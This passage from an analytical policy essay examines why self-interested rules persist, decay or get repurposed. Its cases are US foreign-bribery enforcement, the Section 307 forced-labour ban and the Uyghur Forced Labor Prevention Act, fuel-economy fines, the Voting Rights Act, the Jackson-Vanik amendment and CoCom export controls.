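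But many members were doing little before the pause. At the March 2025 meeting, the Working Group called Poland's plan to improve its record insufficient, regretted Denmark's late reports, and noted that Mexico had no foreign-bribery investigations. The settlements of 2025 and 2026 came from older investigations, so they show that prosecutors in other countries have kept working without American leadership, but not that they will open enough new cases to replace the American ones.

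Some companies may keep complying for their own reasons. A former American anti-corruption official, writing in Just Security, heard from several compliance officers that bribes are a cost they would rather avoid. They also noted that prosecutors have five years to bring a case, so a later administration could punish a bribe paid today. But the official acknowledges that companies with compliance officers were never the main problem, and some companies have reported more requests for bribes since Trump took office. In *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy*, Carothers and Carrier (2026) also see sources of resilience in the United States and abroad, despite what they call a harsh disruption.

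### How one motive produced opposite policies

Congress sought a treaty against foreign bribery in 1988, and Trump suspended enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 2025, for much the same reason: American companies had to obey a rule that their competitors could ignore. Either extending the rule to those competitors or abandoning it would resolve that complaint.

Suppose American companies lose $100 million in profits a year because competitors pay bribes and they cannot. Companies from treaty countries take $60 million of this, and companies from elsewhere take the rest. If every treaty member stopped its own companies from bribing, the Americans would recover $60 million. If the members stopped only half of the bribes, the Americans would recover about $30 million, after years of diplomacy. Letting American companies bribe too might recover more, and sooner, but they would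 have to pay for the bribes, and their competitors could respond with larger ones.

The choice therefore depends partly on who the competitors are. In 1988 many were French and German companies, whose governments were American allies and belonged to the OECD. By 2025 many were Chinese, and China had stayed outside the OECD convention. The United States had also spent almost four decades trying to get other countries to apply the same rule to their companies, with mixed results, so a president could argue more plausibly that the effort had failed.

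Whether the rule lasts also depends on who has the power to decide. Members of Congress would have had to vote publicly to legalise bribery in 1988, whereas a president can tell prosecutors to stop bringing cases. Yandle's theory suggests that politicians will prefer weaker enforcement to open repeal because it avoids a public vote, though an executive order signed in front of reporters is also public.

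The second Trump administration also still wants foreign competitors to face anti-bribery rules. Its guidelines favour cases in which an honest American company lost business because of a bribe. In July 2026 it imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports from Brazil, giving as one reason that Brazil did too little to fight bribery and corruption. It wants a stricter rule for other countries and a looser one for American companies, which would go beyond removing a handicap and give American companies an advantage.

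The load line has been easier to sustain than the bribery convention because enforcing it benefits the country that enforces it. A harbour official can check the mark on a foreign ship and stop the ship from sailing if it is overloaded, which helps domestic shipowners. Under the bribery convention, each government is mainly responsible for prosecuting its own companies. Each case hurts that government politically, and the contracts may go to a competitor from a country that does not prosecute.

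## Can a rule made for one purpose be kept alive by another?

Since 1890 American law has required customs officers to turn away certain goods made by foreign convicts. They can do this at the border without waiting for a prosecutor in another country, much as a harbour official can hold an overloaded ship. Congress later widened the ban to protect American producers, but officials then hardly used it for decades, until human-rights campaigners helped to revive it. American fuel-economy standards, which Congress adopted to save oil, also stagnated and later revived, but since 2025 carmakers have faced no fine for missing them.

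### The ban on goods made with forced labour

The 1890 ban covered only manufactured goods and only convict labour. In Section 307 of the 1930 Tariff Act, Congress extended it to any product made wholly or partly with forced labour. A few members raised humanitarian concerns during the debate, but the Congressional Research Service (2023) describes the central purpose as protecting domestic producers from competition.

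The best evidence for this is an exception Congress wrote into the law, which allowed imports of forced-labour goods if American producers made nothing comparable or could not meet the country's "consumptive demand". Steel pipe from a prison factory was therefore illegal if American mills could supply the whole market. Rubber from a plantation that used forced labour was legal, however the workers were treated, because the United States grew almost none. Some members may have wanted a complete ban and accepted the exception to get any ban passed, but in that case they needed the votes of people with other priorities.

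As American manufacturing moved abroad, domestic producers could no longer meet demand for many products, so importers could use the exception more easily. The ban shrank without a vote as the industries it protected declined. Hillman's model predicts a similar pattern for tariffs. Customs officials issued a burst of orders against Chinese prison-made goods in the early 1990s. But they stopped no products between 2000 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor* (2026).

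By then Section 307 had attracted different supporters. Congress had passed a law against human trafficking in 2000, and campaigners and legislators who worked on the issue wanted to keep goods made by trafficked workers out of American shops. In February 2016 President Obama signed a trade law that removed the exception. Vandenberg (2021), a lawyer who campaigns against trafficking, told the Senate that the change turned Section 307 from a "moribund statutory relic" into a valuable tool. The 2016 law also required the customs agency to report to Congress each year how many times it had refused goods.

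Removing the exception changed the ban's aim as well as the argument for it. The removal extended the ban to products that no American company made, and protecting American producers cannot explain that extension. But the exception had also covered products that American companies made in insufficient quantities, and those companies stood to gain from the change.

Anyone can now report suspected forced labour to customs. If officials find information that "reasonably but not conclusively indicates" forced labour, they issue an order to hold the goods. The importer then has three months to re-export them or show that it made every reasonable effort to find out who produced them. If the evidence becomes conclusive, officials can publish a formal finding and seize the goods.

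In January 2026 the customs agency was enforcing 55 such orders and 8 findings. Some of the orders date from the 1990s, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the agency has blocked more products since the amendment than in the previous 85 years. The orders have also become broader. They used to name a specific product from one company, but since 2018 some have covered a whole category of goods from a region.

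Enforcement problems remained after the amendment. In 2020 the agency told government auditors that staff shortages had led it to drop some investigations, and Congress has since paid for more staff. Campaigners still complain that they don't know what evidence the agency wants. The agency also publishes little about what happens to the goods it holds, so it is hard to judge whether the orders change conditions for workers or only divert the goods to other countries.

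### Shifting the burden of proof

Supply chains make forced labour hard to trace. Suppose an American company imports shirts sewn in Vietnam from Chinese cotton. Under Section 307 alone, customs officials cannot hold the shirts without some evidence that connects them to forced labour at a particular farm or mill. That evidence is hard to get because the Chinese government does not let outsiders investigate freely in Xinjiang, the western region where it has put Uyghurs and other minorities into coercive work programmes.

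The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 reversed this burden. It presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list, involves forced labour. The importer must trace the cotton to somewhere else or provide "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody was forced to produce it, so secrecy now hurts the importer instead of protecting it. Congress had used the same presumption in 2017 for goods made by North Korean workers.

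By March 2026 officials had detained about 42,000 shipments under the act, worth $3.9 billion. They later released some of these, and the United States imports more than $3 trillion of goods a year, so the direct effect on trade is small. The act has probably also led some companies to change suppliers before shipping anything to the border, but detention figures don't count those companies.

Enforcement weakened for a time in 2025, and in December some members of Congress wrote to the government about a relative decline in enforcement actions. The list of companies had grown from 20 in 2022 to 144 by January 2025, then did not grow for a year and a half. In August 2026 the government added 43 companies. *US bans imports from 43 more Chinese firms over forced labour* (Singsit, 2026) describes this as the largest single expansion so far, and WBAP's *43 Firms Banned From U.S. Imports Starting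 August 3* (2026) puts the new total at 187.

Newsroom America reported that the government added three Chinese genomics companies in October over links to forced labour and surveillance. Surveillance has little to do with the aims of either 1930 or 2016. Rivalry with China may be part of why the ban has support, alongside concern for the Uyghurs and the interests of American manufacturers, such as textile companies, that compete with Chinese goods.

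### From import ban to tariff

The ban has also become grounds for a tariff. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorise President Trump's tariffs, and Trump replaced them with a temporary 10 per cent duty on imports. In March the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) began investigating 60 economies for failing to "impose and effectively enforce" bans like the American one on goods made with forced labour.

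On 24 July, duties of 10 to 12.5 per cent took effect on goods from 60 U.S. trading partners, just as earlier temporary duties expired. These economies supply more than 99 per cent of American imports, according to *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed on 60 U.S. Trading Partners* (2026). Troutman's *Forced Labor, Meet Section 301* (2026) notes some exemptions, including goods that enter duty-free under the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico.

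Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Determination in 60 Section 301 Investigations Regarding Forced Labor* (2026) lists the government's four grounds: the lack of such bans abroad undermines the effort to eliminate forced labour, makes existing bans easier to evade, lets companies that use forced labour undercut those that don't, and makes the latter less profitable. The last two grounds are close to the reasoning of 1930.

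The timing suggests that the government mainly wanted to replace the tariffs it had lost. The lower of the new rates matches the expired duty, and importers pay it whether or not their goods were made with forced labour. Small businesses have challenged the tariffs in the US Court of International Trade. They argue that Trump is trying to bring back duties the Supreme Court has already ruled illegal (Reuters, *US small businesses sue Trump administration over new ‘forced labour’ tariffs*, 2026). A spice importer and a watch importer also argue that the government never properly established its forced-labour cases (News From The States, *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say*, 2026).

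The government replies that other countries need to be pressured. When it announced the tariffs, USTR (2026) argued that "decades of moral suasion have not eradicated forced labor". Few countries ban forced-labour imports, and American pressure seems to have produced some promises. Canada and Mexico accepted a ban in their 2020 trade agreement with the United States, and nearly a dozen more countries agreed to adopt one in 2025 and 2026, after the United States imposed tariffs on them. It is too early to know whether they will enforce these bans.

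Section 307 still prohibits imports made with forced labour, whatever happens to the tariffs. But the humanitarian purpose added to this protectionist rule has since given a government a respectable reason for protection.

### Fuel economy after the oil embargo

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States, and the world price roughly quadrupled within months. Congress responded in 1975 by requiring each carmaker to reach a minimum average fuel economy across the cars it sold. The standard rose to 27.5 miles per gallon for 1985, about twice what new cars had achieved in 1974. Congress mainly wanted to reduce the country's dependence on foreign oil. This was a geopolitical gain, so the standards fit the definition of a self-interested rule, although they began as an energy measure and became an environmental rule only later.

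Congress also protected some American jobs by making each carmaker meet the standard separately for the cars it built at home and the cars it imported. A carmaker therefore could not satisfy the law by importing small cars and building only large ones in Detroit. The United Auto Workers had asked for this provision. The carmakers largely opposed the standards.

Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and the government lowered the standard from 27.5 to 26 mpg at the request of Ford and General Motors. Chrysler, which had already spent heavily to reach 27.5, objected, as Coate and Morris's model predicts, but it lost. The standard returned to 27.5 mpg in 1990 and stayed there for two decades. From 1996 to 2001, Congress barred the Transportation Department from spending money on raising it.

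The standards still constrained carmakers in those years, but they covered less of what people drove. Pickups, minivans and sport utility vehicles counted as light trucks, which had an easier target of 20.7 mpg in the late 1990s. Light trucks grew from about a fifth of new vehicles in 1975 to about half by 2004. If every vehicle exactly meets its target, a fleet that is one-fifth trucks averages 25.8 mpg, and a fleet that is half trucks averages 23.6. The shift to trucks therefore lowered the market's required average by more than 2 mpg, with no change to either standard.

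### Revival and removal of the fines

Oil prices rose again in the 2000s, and American soldiers were fighting in Iraq. A group of business executives and retired military officers campaigned for stricter fuel-economy standards to reduce oil imports, while environmentalists wanted them to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. In December 2007 President Bush signed the Energy Independence and Security Act, which required an average of at least 35 mpg by 2020. In April of that year, the Supreme Court had ruled that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the Clean Air Act, which allowed the EPA to limit greenhouse gas emissions from cars. From 2010 the EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the fuel-economy standards, issued their rules together.

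The two aims were easy to combine because burning less petrol both saves oil and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. The boom in American oil production then weakened the case for saving oil but not the case for cutting emissions. In 2020 the United States exported more petroleum than it imported, the first full year it had done so in at least seventy years. The first Trump administration cited the country's changed position in the oil market when it weakened the standards that year.

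President Biden's administration then sharply tightened the fuel-economy standards. In 2022 NHTSA raised them by 8 per cent a year for 2024 and 2025 models and by 10 per cent for 2026. Its 2024 rule set a target of 50.4 mpg by 2031, according to SEMA News; the agency had earlier proposed 58 mpg by 2032.

How much these targets matter depends on the fine for missing them. The law sets it for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which a carmaker's average falls short, multiplied by the number of vehicles it sold. The rate was $5.50 for many years. NHTSA's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy* records years of argument over an increase to $14. The first Trump administration tried to keep the old rate, then postponed the higher one to 2022 models, and the Biden administration applied it from 2019 models onwards. The amounts are considerable for a carmaker that sells a million vehicles averaging 3 mpg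 below the standard:

| Rate per 0.1 mpg | Fine per vehicle | Total fine |
|---|---|---|
| $5.50 | $165 | $165 million |
| $14 | $420 | $420 million |
| $0 | $0 | $0 |

At the $14 rate, the carmaker would gain by spending up to $420 more per vehicle to meet the standard, even if its customers did not value better mileage. At a rate of zero, it would improve mileage only as far as customers would pay for it.

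Congress reduced the fine for missing fuel-economy targets to zero in July 2025. Republicans did this in a large budget law, using a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but is limited to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. Fines are revenue, so the change qualified. Repealing the standards themselves would probably have needed 60 votes. A carmaker that misses its target still breaks the law but owes nothing. NHTSA told carmakers that the change applied retroactively, starting with 2022 models.

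The administration then lowered the targets too. In September 2026 it issued NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which covers model years 2022 to 2031, including millions of cars already on the road. The target for 2031 is now 34.9 mpg, according to *Sean Duffy Finalizes Trump Administration Rollback to 34.9 Miles Per Gallon* (Bennett, 2026). That is 31 per cent below Biden's target for 2031 and well below the nearly 47 mpg that the 2022 rule required for 2026.

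Part of the drop comes from how the agency treats electric vehicles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Key Step* argues that the statute bars the agency from considering them when it sets the standards, and that the previous administration ignored this. A target based only on what petrol cars can do will be lower.

Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026) reports the Transportation Department's claim that the new rule will make the average new vehicle $1,300 cheaper. Higher fuel costs will offset some of this saving. Over 12,000 miles, a car that gets 34.9 mpg uses about 106 more gallons than one that gets 50.4. At $3 a gallon, the extra fuel costs about $318 a year, which would cancel the saving in about four years. This estimate is rough because cars may exceed the new target and the old target counted some electric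 vehicles.

Ford, General Motors and Stellantis welcomed the weaker fuel economy standards, according to the Associated Press's *Trump admin lowers fuel economy standards. Detroit automakers welcome change* (2026). They had spent billions on electric vehicles, partly to meet stricter rules, but unlike the makers of new refrigeration equipment, they did not defend the rules. This is probably because the refrigeration companies expected to profit from their investment if their rule stayed, whereas the carmakers were losing money on most of their electric models and earned their profits from large pickups.

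Tesla profited by selling regulatory credits to carmakers that missed their targets, but one company's interest was not enough to save the fines. The EPA has also moved to abolish its own greenhouse-gas limits for cars. Without those limits or the fines, federal rules give a carmaker hardly any reason to sell cars that are more efficient than its customers want.

### Who revived the rules, and how

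Section 307 is a good example of what Streeck and Thelen call conversion, in which people take over an existing institution for a new aim. Campaigners and legislators who had no stake in American manufacturing took up a law that manufacturers had stopped using. Its wording suited them because it already covered any product, any country and any kind of forced labour. The exception was the only obstacle, and once Congress removed it, anyone with evidence could ask customs to act.

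The fuel-economy standards were only partly converted to a new purpose. Concern about oil security had returned by 2007, and concern about climate change was added to it. The 1975 law also requires officials to set the highest feasible standard after considering, among other things, "the need of the United States to conserve energy", a phrase open to more than one reading. The Biden administration could treat climate change as part of that need, and the Trump administration could conclude that a country with plenty of oil has less need to conserve it. The restriction on considering electric vehicles also made the law poorly suited to climate policy, which depends heavily on replacing petrol cars.

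Vague wording made it easier for officials to adopt a new aim and for their successors to drop it. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act gives officials less discretion, because it presumes that all goods from Xinjiang are made with forced labor, without a fresh decision in each case. Officials can still inspect fewer shipments or stop adding companies to the list, as the slowdown of 2025 showed, but they cannot set the presumption aside without Congress.

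### Does dormancy count as durability?

Section 307 has been law since 1930, but it stopped nothing from 2000 to 2015, so we should not count it as durable for all 96 years. We should classify 2000 to 2015 as hollowing out and the period from 2016 as repurposing. The fuel-economy standards are harder to classify. They stagnated from 1985 to 2007 but still affected which cars companies built, so they became dormant only when Congress removed the fines.

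A dormant law may still be worth having, because reviving it can take less effort than passing a new one. Congress revived Section 307 in 2016 by deleting a single exception, and the Uyghur act then built on the section's powers to detain and seize goods. But Congress could probably have created a new import ban without the old law, since the House passed an earlier version of the Uyghur act by 428 votes to 1. The old law may have mattered more in 2016, when forced labour in Xinjiang was not yet a prominent issue and fewer members were paying attention.

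Letting a rule lie dormant also does harm that reviving it later cannot undo. Throughout the years when the ban stopped nothing, people were still forced to make goods for American customers. A future Congress could restore the fuel-economy fines by changing one number, but carmakers plan new models several years ahead and drivers keep cars for well over a decade. Many of the less efficient cars sold in the meantime would still be on the road in the 2040s.

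## What became of rules adopted for Cold War advantage?

The case for saving oil weakened gradually as American wells produced more, but the Cold War ended much more suddenly, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. By then the United States had several rules that people had supported partly because of the rivalry. Some officials had backed civil rights for black Americans partly to improve the country's reputation abroad. A 1974 law, the Jackson-Vanik amendment, tied trade with communist countries to their citizens' freedom to leave. A Western committee called CoCom kept advanced technology out of the Soviet bloc.

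CoCom closed within three years of the Soviet collapse. The Jackson-Vanik amendment is still law, though it now covers only a few countries. Civil rights law stayed strong for two decades after the collapse, and then the Supreme Court began to dismantle an important part of it.

### Interest convergence

In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states could not require black and white children to attend separate public schools. Black parents had challenged segregated schools for a century, but judges had usually at most told states to make the separate schools equal. In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* (1980), Derrick Bell, a Harvard law professor and former civil rights lawyer, asked why the Court changed course when it did. He argued that black Americans make progress towards equality only when it also serves the interests of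 whites, which he called "interest convergence".

Bell thought white policymakers stood to gain from ending segregation in 1954. It would help the United States compete with communist countries for influence in the newly independent states of Asia and Africa. It would reassure black Americans, many of whom had fought in the Second World War and come home to discrimination and violence. The actor and singer Paul Robeson had said in 1949 that they would never fight the Soviet Union on behalf of people who had oppressed them for generations. Desegregation would also help the South industrialise. Some whites opposed segregation on principle, but Bell considered them too few to end it alone. Yandle made a similar point about his Baptists three years after Bell wrote.

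Bell gave only brief evidence for the Cold War motive. Dudziak (1988), in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, looked for more in State Department records and the government's court filings. In December 1952, Truman's Justice Department filed a brief against school segregation in *Brown*. Its lawyers warned that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" (quoted in Inkstick) and, according to Emory Law, quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson. When the Court ruled, the government's Voice of America broadcast the news in 34 languages.

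Lawyers use any argument that might win, so the brief alone proves little about motives. The State Department's records are better evidence, because they show that officials considered segregation a serious problem for foreign policy. But neither source shows what the justices thought, and their opinion in *Brown* does not mention foreign policy. Justice William O. Douglas recalled that the first question at his first press conference in India was why America tolerated lynching, but he was a liberal who would probably have voted against segregation anyway. Luck also mattered. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who had doubts about desegregating schools, died in 1953 before the Court decided the case. His successor, Earl Warren, persuaded the other justices to rule unanimously.

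### Objections to Bell's thesis

In *Rethinking the Interest-Convergence Thesis* (2011), the legal scholar Justin Driver argued that Bell treated blacks and whites as if each group had a single set of interests. He also argued that Bell understated how much American race relations had changed, and gave too little credit to the black citizens who fought for their rights and the white judges who ruled in their favour. He considered the thesis almost impossible to refute, because it treats a win for black plaintiffs as proof that interests converged and a loss as proof that they diverged.

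Bell's own article supports the objection that neither whites nor blacks had a single interest. It describes poorer whites who felt betrayed by *Brown*, and black educators who cared more than civil rights lawyers did about improving all-black schools. The charge that the thesis cannot be refuted is more serious, but historians can partly answer it by documenting the interests whites had before a decision, as Dudziak did.

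There is also a strong case that *Brown* had mainly domestic causes. The NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, won a Supreme Court case against Missouri's whites-only law school in 1938, before the Cold War. Millions of black southerners had moved to northern cities, where they could vote, and Truman's advisers thought those votes might decide the 1948 election. In *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights* (2004), the legal historian Michael Klarman attributes *Brown* mostly to long-term changes like these and treats the Cold War as one influence among several. Dudziak also accepts that moral conviction, elections and black political pressure mattered.

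The Cold War also hindered civil rights work. Southern politicians accused the NAACP of communism, and the State Department cancelled Robeson's passport in 1950. *Brown* is a doubtful example of a self-interested rule, since the Court might well have ruled the same way without the Cold War. But the diplomatic motive was real, so we can still ask what happened to civil rights law after that motive faded.

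### From *Brown* to the Voting Rights Act

*Brown* changed few schools at first. Bell reports that at the end of the 1950s, fewer than 200,000 black children in 17 states and Washington, D.C. attended classes with white children, and the deep South had not begun to desegregate. The delay harmed American diplomacy less than it harmed the children because, as Dudziak points out, the ruling improved the country's image abroad whether or not desegregation followed. The Justice Department had suggested in 1952 that the Court give school districts time to comply.

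Southern defiance turned some judges with little sympathy for desegregation into defenders of *Brown*. They were angry at officials who ignored their orders, and were now defending their own authority as well as the rights of black children. Bell recalled winning at least one case because a hostile judge had lost patience with the school board.

Congress passed Civil Rights Acts in 1957, 1960 and 1964. The 1957 act created the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. The 1964 act banned discrimination in jobs, restaurants and hotels, let the government withhold money from segregated schools, and created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Secretary of State Dean Rusk testified for the bill in 1963, partly on foreign policy grounds. Mass protests in southern cities and televised police violence probably did more to get it passed.

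Voting was the hardest problem. Louisiana had cut the number of registered black voters from 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904 with rules that did not mention race, as Justice Elena Kagan recounts in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). Whenever a court struck down one such rule in the early 1960s, states adopted another.

Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 required states and localities with a record of suppressing votes to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Section 2 let voters anywhere in the country sue over discrimination. In six southern states, almost as many black people registered in the five years after the Act passed as in the previous hundred.

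These new voters gave southern politicians a reason to support the law. Senator Strom Thurmond of South Carolina, who had spoken for more than 24 hours against the Civil Rights Act of 1957, voted in 1982 to extend the Voting Rights Act. Congress renewed Section 5 four times, most recently in 2006, by 390 votes to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate.

### The Supreme Court narrows the act

The Court first weakened Section 2 in 1980, when it ruled that black voters in Mobile, Alabama, had to prove that officials meant to discriminate. Private plaintiffs filed 10 lawsuits over the weakening of minority votes the following year, down from 60 the year before. Congress overturned the ruling in 1982 by making proof of discriminatory results enough to win a case.

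In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed federal approval under Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that the formula used data from the 1960s and 1970s and that the South had changed. Congress could have updated the data in 2006, but a new debate over which states to cover might have split the coalition behind the renewal. Section 5 has been unusable since the ruling. Texas announced the same day it would enforce a voter-identification law that a federal court had blocked under Section 5.

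A 2021 Supreme Court decision made it much harder to challenge restrictions on casting a ballot under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Justice Kagan writes that no such challenge has succeeded since. In 2023 the Court unexpectedly upheld a Section 2 challenge to Alabama's congressional map, but the reprieve lasted only three years.

On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three against a Louisiana map with two majority-black districts. Voters who challenge a map under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act must now produce evidence that strongly suggests the state discriminated on purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains that they must also offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that achieves all of the state's legitimate goals. Those goals can include helping one political party.

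To see how hard this is, suppose a state has six districts and nearly all its black voters are Democrats. The legislature draws one majority-black district because it wants Republicans to win the other five. The challengers propose a map with a second majority-black district. That district would elect a Democrat, leaving Republicans with four seats instead of five, so the challengers would lose.

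Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution bans only intentional racial discrimination in voting, so Congress cannot go much further. He added that black voters now take part in elections about as much as everyone else, and that courts should not let Democrats disguise a complaint about partisan maps as one about race. He also said that challengers do not have to prove intent outright. Writers at Just Security reply that the Court has returned Section 2 to the meaning Congress rejected in 1982. By mid-May, some states had eliminated majority-minority districts for the November elections or were considering it.

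### Can the end of the Cold War explain the narrowing?

The dates fit poorly with a Cold War explanation. Bell thought that black and white interests were already diverging in the 1970s, when the Court limited desegregation plans that would have combined city and suburban schools. The Mobile ruling came four months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, when US-Soviet relations were very poor. In her later book *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), Dudziak argues that the Vietnam War had replaced race as the main threat to America's image by the late 1960s. If so, the diplomatic motive faded soon after Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, yet Congress later strengthened the act.

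Civil rights law also outlasted the Cold War. Congress strengthened the ban on job discrimination in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, and renewed Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act almost unanimously 15 years later.

School desegregation fits the Cold War explanation slightly better. The share of black southern students in majority-white schools rose from almost nothing in 1954 to about 44 per cent in 1988, then fell to 23 per cent by 2011, according to the Civil Rights Project at UCLA. But in 1991 the Supreme Court made it easier for school districts to escape desegregation orders, continuing a trend that began in the 1970s. Housing patterns and the growing number of Hispanic students also affected the figures.

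Party politics better explains the fate of the Voting Rights Act. Most members of both parties voted for it in 1965. Black voters have since become overwhelmingly Democratic, so Republicans can gain seats when majority-black districts disappear. Republican presidents appointed all six justices in the Louisiana majority, and Democratic presidents appointed the three dissenters. President Biden's lawyers asked the Court to set aside the ruling against Louisiana's map, and President Trump's later asked it to uphold that ruling.

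Diplomats might have objected to the recent rulings if Soviet propagandists could still exploit them. Nobody can test this, and the Soviet threat did not prevent the Mobile ruling.

### Trade and the right to leave

In August 1972 the Soviet government imposed a heavy tax on emigrants with higher education, which mainly affected Jews who wanted to leave for Israel. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to a trade bill, and Congress passed the amended bill in December 1974. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023), the amendment denies normal trade status to certain communist and formerly communist countries if they stop their citizens from emigrating or charge them more than a nominal amount to leave. Without that status, a country's exports usually face much higher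 tariffs. The president can waive the condition if doing so would promote emigration, but must renew the waiver each year, and Congress can object.

The amendment's supporters had different motives. Jewish organisations wanted to help the emigrants. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, disliked both imports and communism. Jackson distrusted détente, President Nixon's policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union, and wanted the Soviets to make concessions in return for better relations. Nixon and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, opposed the amendment. The amendment would probably not have passed without the campaign for Soviet Jews, so it is hard to say whether the geopolitical or the humanitarian motive was decisive.

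Its effect on emigration is also in dispute. The figures below are approximate.

| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 35,000 | Congress debates the amendment, and the Soviets stop collecting the tax |
| 1975 | 13,000 | The amendment is in force, and the Soviets reject its terms |
| 1979 | 51,000 | The two countries sign an arms-control treaty |
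| 1984 | 900 | Relations are poor after the invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1989 | 71,000 | Mikhail Gorbachev is liberalising the country |

Kissinger argued that quiet diplomacy had been working and that the amendment ruined it. Emigration did drop sharply after 1973. Defenders reply that the threat of the amendment got rid of the tax, and that the Soviets let more people leave in 1979 because they hoped for better trade terms. Natan Sharansky, a Jewish activist whom the Soviets imprisoned for nine years, later praised the amendment for penalizing oppression. But emigration rose and fell with overall US-Soviet relations, so the number of emigrants is weak evidence of the amendment's own effect.

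Romania offers clearer evidence of the Jackson-Vanik amendment's effect. It had normal trade status under a waiver, and in 1982 it announced an education tax on emigrants much like the Soviet one. The Reagan administration said it would end the waiver, and Romania dropped the tax in 1983. The amendment seems to have worked best on a small country that already had trade benefits to lose. The Soviet Union had no such benefits at stake, because the United States had suspended its normal trade status in 1951.

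### Still in force after the Soviet collapse

Russia allowed free emigration after 1991, and American presidents certified from 1994 that it complied with the Jackson-Vanik amendment's emigration requirements. Congress still kept the amendment in force against Russia for another 18 years. Members found that they could demand other concessions, even on farm exports, in return for lifting it. In 2002, for example, Russian restrictions on American chicken helped to stall a repeal bill.

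Members of Congress similarly turned the annual review of China's trade status into a debate about political prisoners, Tibet and arms sales after the Chinese army killed protesters near Tiananmen Square in 1989. In 1993 President Clinton made renewal depend on progress in human rights, but he dropped the condition a year later under pressure from business. In 2000 Congress agreed to give China permanent normal trade status. The emigration rule behind the review had served a broader human-rights campaign for about a decade, although the campaign never persuaded a president to withhold renewal.

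The amendment ended for Russia because American companies stood to lose money. Russia joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in August 2012. WTO members must give one another normal trade status unconditionally, so while the amendment applied to Russia, American exporters could not claim all the tariff cuts that Russia had promised, although their European and Asian competitors could.

Human rights advocates in Congress would give up the amendment's broad trade penalty only in exchange for narrower sanctions on individuals. They attached the Magnitsky Act, named after Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian tax adviser who died in a Moscow jail in 2009 after accusing officials of a huge fraud. The act ordered the government to bar those responsible for his death, or for other serious abuses in Russia, from entering the United States and to freeze their American assets. The Senate passed the combined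 bill by 92 votes to 4 in December 2012. Congress extended the sanctions to abusers worldwide in 2016, and Canada, Britain and the European Union have since adopted similar laws.

The Jackson-Vanik amendment still applies to eight countries. Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan receive normal trade status only temporarily, and Belarus, Cuba and North Korea do not receive it. American presidents have certified since 1997 that Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan allow free emigration. Members of Congress have introduced bills to release them from the amendment since the early 2000s, but none got out of committee in the first two decades.

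Almost no one defends the amendment's original purpose. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Risch, Daines, Murphy, Shaheen Introduce Bill to Increase American Prosperity*, Senator Chris Murphy calls the amendment "once a useful tool" but now an obstacle to partnerships in Central Asia.

 

Murphy credits it with helping to coerce the Soviet Union into treating Jews and other minorities better. Some human rights groups still see it as leverage. In 2020, two of them urged the Senate to press the State Department to stop certifying Tajikistan, where conditions were worsening.

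Repeal has been slow because it would change little, since imports from these countries already pay the normal tariff. The repeal bill has sponsors from both parties, including Michael Bennet of Colorado, who joined in July 2026 (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet Joins Bipartisan Legislation to Repeal Outdated Jackson-Vanik Trade Restrictions*, 2026). American manufacturers also have a larger stake in the region than before. *U.S. Midterms Hand Democrats a Central Asia Agenda They Helped Build* (Bland, 2026) describes a $4.2 billion locomotive deal with Kazakhstan and an Uzbek order for 22 Boeing airliners. Both countries were still under the amendment in November 2026.

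### CoCom and its veto

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Its members wanted to keep technology from a rival, not to make the technology safer, but we include it because it is the nearest precedent for today's American controls on chip exports to China.

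CoCom's members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses. A West German company that wanted to sell a listed machine tool to Poland first applied to its own government. If the government favoured the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, and all 16 other members had to agree. The United States objected most often.

This veto had no legal force, because CoCom rested on an informal understanding, not a treaty. Each government enforced the controls through its own laws, and some enforced them carelessly. In 1987 the public learned that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling equipment, which American officials believed would help them make quieter submarine propellers. Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years, and Japan tightened its controls.

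The controls were expensive for exporters. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) that they had cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. European governments, which traded more with the Soviet bloc, had for decades pressed for shorter lists. The members cut the lists heavily in 1990 and 1991 as communist governments fell.

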